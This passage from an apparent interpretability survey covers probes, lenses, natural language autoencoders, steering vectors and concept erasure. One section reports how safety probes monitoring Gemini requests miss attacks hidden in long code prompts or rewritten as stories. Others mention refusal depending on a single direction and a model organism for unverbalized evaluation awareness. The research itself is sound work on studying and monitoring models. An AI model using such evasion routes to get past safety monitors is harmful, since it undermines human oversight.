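Sparse autoencoders offered a possible way to make probes less sensitive to such problems. These networks learn a large set of directions, called features, many of which people can interpret, and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features might need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, by performance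 on validation data and measured the chosen method on test data. They then repeated the selection with probes built on sparse autoencoder features added to the five.

With plenty of balanced data, the new probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. There was no average gain with scarce or unbalanced training data either. For mislabelled data and for test data that differed from the training data, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the new probes directly with logistic regression, which did better on average. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with the test sentences in other languages. The autoencoder had a feature for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also relied on less relevant features, including one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the AUROC by just 0.024.

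Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced a different shift when they developed probes to monitor requests to Gemini. They trained the probes on short prompts, but an attacker can hide a short request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The table gives error rates for some of their classifiers.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
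|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Probe with a sliding window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging a linear probe's scores across all tokens makes it almost useless on long prompts, since a harmful request of 100 tokens has only about 1/9,000 of the weight in a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest moving average instead solves this, but gives harmless text many more chances to cross the threshold. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected the sliding-window probe, which is nonlinear. It passes activations through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest.

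This probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The results informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Deliberate evasion remained a problem. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%.

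### Reading with the model's vocabulary

A probe can only look for a concept that someone thought to label. The logit lens instead applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. This works if the intermediate layer already stores concepts along the directions that the unembedding reads, which is more likely near the end of the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that, on an example text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

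The tuned lens, introduced in the same paper, replaces h with Ah + b, where the matrix A and vector b are trained separately for each layer so that the resulting token probabilities match the model's final output. Its predictions match that output better, but they can hide intermediate steps. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a middle layer may represent "France" before the model has computed "Paris". The tuned lens can lower its training error by predicting "Paris" from "France". Researchers at Anthropic found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer like this.

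Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It measures how a small change in the activation would affect the output:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a small change in layer ℓ at position t changes the final state at position t′, where t′ is the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one vocabulary token, and its inner product with h works as a probe for that token without labelled examples.

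The lens averages Jacobians over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its role in that prompt. In a question about capitals, strengthening "France" makes "Paris" more likely, but in most other texts it does not. Averaging keeps the effects that recur, such as making the model more likely to say "France" at some point. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that averaging favours directions whose effects last over many tokens, stay consistent across contexts and reach the output. A feature that matters only briefly, or has opposite effects in different contexts, should therefore be harder to see.

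The lens can reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the output. Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. At one token of that sentence, the top readings moved from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

The lens also misses a great deal. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Combinations of up to about 25 lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. A concept can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. In one test, Claude correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when Claude was asked about the part of speech.

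Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Othello-GPT study, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda agreed that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens and gives access to a kind of working memory. Nanda attributed its advantage over the tuned lens to its use of small interventions instead of correlations. The tuned lens is fitted to the model's outputs, so it captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, while the Jacobian lens measures the effect of a tiny change that leaves the rest of the computation nearly the same. Most of the Jacobian lens's measured gain over the logit lens came from counting effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

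Nanda expected many false positives and recommended the lens for suggesting hypotheses more than for confirming them. In a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team reproduced the results on multilingual text but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of experimental errors or the weaker model. They needed only 25 short prompts to compute the lens. They also found that on ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", an idea that no single English token expresses.

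*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows that the accuracy of a Jacobian lens reading can depend heavily on the choice of words. The researchers tried to predict from activations just before a reply whether a specially prepared model would produce a certain marker. With Anthropic's word list, the reading had a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. An extended list raised the median to 0.717, though one benchmark stayed near chance.

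### Putting an activation into words

A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

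‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. To get readable text from the start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. After full training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30 to 40% after the first stage.

Reconstruction can be good even when a description is false, because the two copies could develop a private code that doesn't depend on the ordinary meaning of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The descriptions still contained many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that was not in the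 text. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Readers can check a description's claims about the input against the text, but claims about what the model is computing are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not count even an implausible description as false, because it might still describe the computation. Training data and interventions can provide further evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language. In another example, the descriptions indicated that Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit".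 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the residual stream. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Activation inversion avoids descriptions altogether. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction v. The score of a text x is

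s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t. Anyone can verify this score by running the original model on the text. The usual way to find such examples is to search a large corpus, but the best match there may be weak. For activations from held-out passages, the average cosine, adjusted for what all activations have in common, was 0.60 for the best match among 10 million tokens and 0.80 for a single generated text.

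De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested whether a direction's meaning can be identified from the texts. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 334 known concepts and asked another language model to pick the concept from ten options, using the output of one method at a time. It was right 95.8% of the time with texts from activation inversion, 92.8% with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, 85.3% with the Jacobian lens and 61.4% with corpus search. The first two methods were statistically tied, but on prompts that require an unstated intermediate fact, the autoencoder named the fact in 81.5% of cases and activation inversion in only 50.0%.

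A text with a high cosine activates the direction, but it may not show everything the direction responds to. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features from the generated texts, then used the descriptions to predict which other passages would activate each feature. They identified only 38% of the passages that did, compared with 71% when they used descriptions based on corpus examples, probably because the generated texts were too similar to one another. For 6.5% of features, none of 64 attempts produced a text that activated the feature. Failures were common for features that respond to position in lists and tables, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a feature is active.

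## Adding: steering vectors

Unlike probes and lenses, steering changes a model's output. It adds a vector v, at strength α, to the residual stream. The experimenter chooses v, α, the layer and the token positions that receive the vector. Early methods computed v by subtracting one activation from another. Newer methods often train v, much like part of the model.

### From two prompts to a steered sentence

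Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of prompts and no training. One of their examples changes the sentiment of text from GPT-2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1,600 entries in its residual stream. The procedure is:

1. Write two prompts that differ in the property of interest. Here they are "Love" and "Hate". If one has fewer tokens, pad it on the right until the lengths match.
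2. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual stream just before a chosen layer, at every token position.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position. Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels.
4. Run the model on a new text, "I hate you because", as far as the chosen layer.
5. Multiply the differences by α and add them to the stream, starting at the beginning of the text.
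6. Let the remaining layers run, and sample a continuation as usual.

Adding the vector changed the model's continuation from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The method adds the vector only at the first few positions, which line up with the tokens of the two short prompts. The vector still affects the words the model generates afterwards, because attention heads at later positions read from the altered positions.

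Turner and colleagues searched for a good strength, usually between 3 and 20, and a good layer, usually between 6 and 24. They also tried different prompt pairs, and for each published example they picked the most compelling of three continuations. The examples therefore show what the method can do, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

In one of the larger tests, adding a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. In another, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the success rate of OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, from 44.5% to 56.4% for negative reviews and from 17.5% to 43.2% for positive ones. Prompting reached only 36.5% and 30.7%, but it was a weak baseline because OPT had not been trained to follow instructions. The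 steered text was also less fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how unlikely another model finds the text) above 20, compared with about 9 for unsteered text.

### Averages and ready-made directions

Two prompts always differ in more ways than the experimenter intended. "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and frequency as well as sentiment, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced the problem by averaging over many pairs:

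v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ shows the behaviour and xᵢ⁻ does not. In their data, each pair used the same multiple-choice question with opposite answers. They added v at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive α to strengthen the behaviour and a negative α to weaken it.

This vector v is the difference of means from the section on probes. Averaging over n pairs shrinks differences that vary independently from pair to pair, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but does not shrink differences that recur in every pair. If the positive examples are always longer, for instance, the vector may also make the model's answers longer.

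Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare the mean difference with two other estimators: the weights of a classifier and the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. The principal component can miss the behaviour entirely. For example, if four pairs give the differences (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 3) and (2, −3), and the first entry represents the behaviour, the mean is (2, 0), which points along the behaviour. The first principal component is (0, 1), because only the second entry varies. Its sign is also arbitrary, so the experimenter needs a further check to learn which way to push.

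The effect of a steering vector depends on the examples used to compute it as well as the formula. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, November 2026) examined how GPT-6 Astra had made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. Astra had noticed that the small model often got stuck in loops, so it wrote short synthetic texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and built that direction into the model's weights. ZhiW showed that this change was equivalent to a form of steering. A direction computed from Qwen's own outputs worked substantially less well. One likely reason is that real outputs with and without loops also differ in many other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem.

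Sparse autoencoders supply directions without any contrasting prompts. Each feature has an output vector, and an experimenter can choose a feature by its description and add that vector. In a 2024 demonstration, researchers at Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature to a fixed value c differs slightly from adding a fixed amount. If the feature's current value is f(h) and its output vector is d, the edit replaces h with h + (c − f(h))d, so it adds less of d when the feature is already active.

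### Training the vector

Subramani and colleagues had used gradient descent to find a separate vector for each sentence. To steer towards a concept in general, one can train a single vector on many prompts while the model's weights stay frozen. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* sets out two common objectives. The first is ordinary language modelling, which means choosing v to maximise

Σ log P(y_c | x, with αv added)

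where x is a prompt and y_c a response that expresses the concept. The second, reference-free preference steering, also uses a neutral response y to the same prompt. Training rewards the vector for making y_c more likely than y. A further term covers the opposite case, in which the edit removes the vector's direction from the activation and the neutral response should win.

An average describes how activations differ between two sets of texts, but not how the later layers use that difference. Gradient descent works backwards from the output through those layers, so it can find a vector that has more effect or fewer side effects. However, the objective doesn't require the vector to resemble an activation that the model produces on ordinary text.

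Adding a single trained vector can sometimes match the effect of fine-tuning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn something implicit in their fine-tuning data and then use it to answer quite different questions. Fine-tuning these models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, often had nearly the same effect as adding one constant vector. A vector trained directly did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks that involved no hidden trigger.

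| Estimator | What it requires | How it gives v |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | Two prompts | Subtract one activation from the other |
| Difference of means | Many contrasting examples | Average the differences |
| First principal component | Many contrasting examples | Find the direction in which the differences vary most |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained autoencoder and a suitable feature | Take the feature's output vector |
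| Training on text | Prompts with example responses | Make the examples more likely |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems and a way to score answers | Make high-scoring answers more likely |

### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

Early papers on steering tested their methods on different models and behaviours, which made the methods hard to compare. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tests, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any one is zero, so an answer that expressed the concept but ignored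 the instruction scored zero.

Prompting scored highest, averaging about 0.9 out of 2, followed by the best fine-tuning method at a little over 0.7. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent scored about 0.54, while the difference of means reached only about 0.24 and sparse autoencoder features about 0.17. The difference of means was among the best methods at detecting a concept in a text, so its poor result in steering doesn't mean that it failed to find the concept.

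These results reverse the ranking that Turner and colleagues found with OPT, probably in part because the Gemma models were much better at following instructions. A prompt is simpler and more effective for someone who only wants a chatbot to mention a topic. Steering has other advantages. For example, its strength can vary continuously, and it uses no tokens in the context window. Trained vectors have also improved since AxBench, and some are now competitive with prompts and fine-tuning.

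*Why Steering Works* (2026) trained steering vectors, LoRA matrices and direct weight updates with the same objectives, then varied the strength of each. With all three, pushing harder towards the concept eventually reduced the general quality of the answers.

Normalisation explains part of this for vectors. Each block receives a rescaled copy of h + αv. If αv is perpendicular to h and equally long, the copy has a cosine of 0.71 with the original h. If αv is three times as long, the cosine falls to 0.32, so the block's input depends mostly on v and only weakly on the text. The effect of α also depends on the length of v, so a strength of 5 may be mild for a short vector but ruin the output for a long one.

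### Monitoring and steering with one direction

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) uses a single direction for both purposes. Given a description of a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, a language model writes system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait and questions that could bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of answers.

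To monitor the trait, Chen and colleagues measured the activation along this vector at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this measurement correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Most of the correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. Among prompts of the same kind the correlation was weaker, so the measurement is less useful for detecting subtle changes.

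Chen and colleagues found that adding a trait's vector strengthened the trait and subtracting it weakened the trait. They also added the vector while fine-tuning on data that would normally instil the trait, then stopped adding it after training. This reduced how much of the trait the model acquired, because the vector had already moved the activations in the direction that training would have moved them, so the weights changed less.

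*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) likewise reports a direction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that could both predict and produce a behaviour. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe predicted with 87% accuracy which of two ways it would respond. Adding the probe's direction raised the rate of one of these responses from 0% to 86%. Adding a random direction of the same length changed nothing. This control matters because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model.

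A steering vector may change a model's self-reports about a trait more than its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models on questionnaires about risk and on tasks that involved taking risks, using the same vectors at the same strength for both. They compared nine ways of extracting a vector and found that the directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behaviour. A steering experiment that measures only self-reports could therefore find a change of character that doesn't appear in the model's behaviour.

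### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Gradient descent can also train a vector on rewards. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used problems in mathematics. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 problems, and a program checked whether they were correct. The training signal for an answer y to problem x was

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − average reward for problem x

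where r is the reward. Training made answers with a positive signal more likely and answers with a negative signal less likely, and it could do this only by changing the vectors.

In 2025, Sinii and colleagues showed that training one such vector per layer can match full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a stream of 3,584 entries, so this means training 100,352 numbers instead of the model's 7.6 billion. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained about as many without an answer key. They had the model answer each problem repeatedly and counted its most common answer as correct. With the resulting vectors, the model scored 76.67% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, slightly higher than with vectors trained on the true answers. The vectors also improved results on 4,500 problems not used in training.

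To find out what such vectors do, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at one layer at a time. At most layers, the vector gave a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The last layer's vector was the easiest to understand because only the unembedding follows it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector closed over half of the gap between the original and the fully trained model, mainly by making the word "To" more likely at the start of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

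An opening word like "To" starts the model on a style of answer in which it makes better use of the mathematical abilities it already has. Turner and colleagues had doubted that adding vectors could teach a model a new skill, and this result gives no reason to think otherwise. But vectors at earlier layers improved results more than the vector at the last layer did, so a good opening word is not the whole explanation.

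The vectors partly transfer to related models. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B 74% as much as its own vectors did, but they made the instruction-tuned version perform worse.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most of the figures so far are averages, and a vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. For a question with two possible answers, a natural measure is the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other. Steering works on that question if it increases this gap. If the change in the gap roughly follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, steering reduces the gap on about 31% of questions.

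In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the reliability of difference-of-means vectors depended strongly on the behaviour, and that some behaviours hardly responded at all. Part of the variation came from superficial biases, such as sensitivity to whether the desired answer was option A or option B. Some vectors also stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

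Braun tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, and found two properties of the activations that predicted such failures. One was directional agreement, the cosine between each difference h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) and the average difference. If the differences all have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is c, then with many pairs the typical cosine between a difference and the mean is √c. For c = 0.04 this is only 0.2, so the mean describes none of the pairs well.

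The second property was how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector. One measure of this is the discriminability index,

d′ = (m₊ − m₋)/s

where m₊ and m₋ are the average readings of the two groups and s is the typical spread within a group. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with a higher d′. Both properties come from the training activations alone, so a researcher can check them before steering anything.

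Changing the prompts did not make steering vectors reliable. Braun et al. (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. The vectors from different types often pointed in different directions, but no type was clearly the best.

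Braun's explanation is that many behaviours have a nonlinear representation, which no fixed vector can approximate well. Another possibility is that a good vector exists but averaging fails to find it. Hewitt (2026) argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and damage text quality less. The title of a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, names the relevant distinction. The form of an intervention is what it does to the activation, such as adding a fixed vector, and the estimator is the procedure that finds the vector.

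Braun varied the prompts but used only one estimator, so the failures could be due to either. The AxBench scores support Hewitt's view, since a trained direction scored more than twice as high as an averaged one. But AxBench reports average scores for expressing a concept, and a vector with a high average may still push some inputs the wrong way. A direct test would be to train vectors on Braun's 36 datasets and count the questions they still push the wrong way. Hewitt does not take the success of trained vectors as support for the linear representation hypothesis, because the same note describes a single trained vector with four unrelated effects at four different strengths.

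### How an added vector takes effect

The added vector reaches the output by several routes. The unembedding and the MLP neurons read it directly. It can also change where an attention head attends, through the queries and keys, or what the head copies, through the values.

If the experimenter adds αv at every position, the effect on what the head copies is easy to calculate. Let aⱼ be the head's attention weight on position j, and let W be the combined matrix that turns the stream at that position into the head's output. Leaving out normalisation, the output becomes

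Σ aⱼW(hⱼ + αv) = Σ aⱼWhⱼ + αWv

because the weights aⱼ sum to one. Wherever the head attends, it adds the same vector αWv to the stream. Steering thus produces a second constant vector at each head, on top of the one that the experimenter added.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested how much steering depends on changes in where attention heads attend. They steered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, one from each family, with vectors that control refusal. They froze every attention weight at its value from the unsteered run, so the heads could copy altered content but could not change where they attended. Performance fell by only 8.83%. The vectors Wv also often translated into meaningful words, even when v itself did not.

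Sinii and colleagues found much the same with their vectors for mathematics. In the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, feeding the vector into the queries or keys of any single head had little effect. Feeding it into the MLP block and the values of one particular head gave the full gain, most of which came through the MLP block. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could not trace attention's share of the gain to a single head, but about 70% of the gain remained when the vector skipped attention.

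The shift caused by adding a steering vector changes as it moves through the layers. Sinii and colleagues found that one layer after the addition, the shift was nearly the same for all tokens, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average shift. In later layers it became less uniform but kept a common direction. It was also almost perpendicular to the vectors they had trained at those layers, so an early vector does not work by turning into the later one.

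Vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues found that averaged and trained vectors at the same layer had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, yet acted through largely the same connections in the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable, because for any steering vector v, many other vectors would produce the same behaviour on every test. In the simplest case, no later component reads some vector u, so adding v + u has exactly the same effect as adding v.

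This limits what we can infer from a successful vector about the model's own representation, but not all directions are interchangeable. When Sinii and colleagues trained two more vectors in the middle of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each forced to be perpendicular to the original vector at its layer, neither performed as well as the original.

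## Removing: projection and concept erasure

Adding a vector shows how a model responds to a concept, but not whether the model was already using it. To find out, researchers remove the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They also remove concepts for fairness, for example to keep a classifier from using gender. "Removal" can mean several different edits, which can have quite different effects on the same activation.

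### Four kinds of removal

Suppose that negative reviews read 5 along a unit direction v, positive reviews read 7, and the two are equally common.

- Subtracting a fixed vector, such as 2v, changes the readings to 3 and 5. They are as far apart as before, so this is steering with a negative strength and removes no information.
- Projecting to zero, h − (v·h)v, makes both readings 0.
- Setting the component to its average, h − (v·h − 6)v, makes both readings 6.
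- Concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the sentiment, along v or any other direction.

Projecting to zero and setting the component to its average destroy the same information, but zero is a bad target here. The model has only ever produced readings between 5 and 7, so we shouldn't expect later layers to treat 0 as neutral. A neuron that fires more strongly as the reading falls would respond to 0 as if the review were extremely negative.

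Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such edits on a common scale. They take two matched prompts with readings a and a′ and midpoint m, and define the dose of replacing a with c as

λ = 2(m − c)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives a prompt its partner's reading. Replacing the positive review's reading of 7 with 0 is a dose of −6, far more than is needed to swap the readings. For the negative review, setting the reading to 0 is a dose of +6, which strengthens the signal the edit was meant to remove. Replacing each reading with the average can also work poorly. If 90% of the reviews are negative, the average is 5.2, and the doses are −0.8 for positive reviews and +0.8 for negative ones. The edit then gives positive reviews nearly the same reading as negative ones and hardly changes the negative ones.

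Removing one direction can have a large effect on behaviour, and refusal in chat models, for example, depends largely on a single direction.

### Iterative null-space projection

Projecting out the direction of one linear probe often leaves the concept readable along others. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
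2. Project the activations onto the classifier's null space, which contains the vectors that it reads as zero. For a concept with two values, this removes one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

One test of this method used GloVe vectors for the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before removal, 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", reduced accuracy only to 80.7%.

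The procedure can remove more than necessary. In the example from the section on probes, the activation was h = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1), where y was truth and z an unrelated feature, and the classifier learned the direction (1, −1). Projecting out this direction leaves both entries equal to y/2 + z. True and false statements still have different averages, so the procedure continues, and the second round removes the only direction left, along with z. Projecting out the difference of means, (2, 0), instead removes y in one step and leaves z intact.

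This alternative is called mean projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection and changed the rest of the space less.

### When linear classifiers fail

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one projection can be enough. They proved that these conditions are equivalent:

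- No linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess, which ignores the activation.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, such as the one used in logistic regression.

If all groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier can do no better under a convex loss than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with its group's average never raises the loss. After the replacement, the classifier receives the same input every time, so its output is constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant guess lowers the loss.

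The link with covariance is a short calculation. Let z_j be 1 for examples in group j and 0 for the rest. Then

Cov(h_i, z_j) = P(group j) × (average of h_i in group j − overall average of h_i)

which is zero exactly when the two averages match.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy. If one group has the readings −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because its loss is lowest when the reading has zero weight.

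### The smallest edit

Many maps make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least. Let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations, and C the matrix of covariances between the activation and the concept. With W = Σ^(−1/2), the map is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WC. Multiplying by W "whitens" the activations, giving them the same variance in every direction. P picks out the part that covaries with the concept, W⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and the map subtracts the result from h. If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.

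For a concept with two values the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference of means and q = Σ⁻¹δ. Then

r(h) = h − [q·(h − μ)/(q·δ)] δ

LEACE therefore reads along the covariance-corrected difference of means and writes along the plain one. Mean projection reads and writes along δ.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional example. The first entry, x₁, is +1 or −1 at random and is independent of the concept z, which is also +1 or −1. The second entry is x₂ = x₁ + z. Here μ = (0, 0), δ = (0, 2), and Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so q = (−2, 2) and q·δ = 4. The formula gives r(h) = h − (0, x₂ − x₁) = (x₁, x₁).

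| Activation | Concept | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods make the concept unrecoverable, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. This is because mean projection discards the whole second entry, including the part that came from x₁, while LEACE subtracts only z.

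The general proof treats each entry of the activation as a separate problem. The edited entry must have zero covariance with the concept and be as close as possible to the original. If covariance is the inner product, "uncorrelated" means "perpendicular", so the closest permitted value is a projection. Whitening turns this projection into an ordinary geometric one. Because every entry gets its own best approximation, the same map is the smallest edit under any inner product used to measure the change, though only among affine maps (a matrix plus a constant) that do not use the example's label.

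Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides, using its activations for short biographies. Removing one direction reduced gender prediction to chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased activations.

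### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model relies on a property by erasing it. The study used null-space projection to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. One control removed the same number of random directions. Another gave the model back the property's correct labels and retrained the output layer, to check that losing the property explained the worse predictions.

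Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.65%. Restoring the part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97.26%. In a version of the test that masked the word to be predicted, accuracy fell by 74 points for conjunctions but only 9 points for nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a", after the removal.

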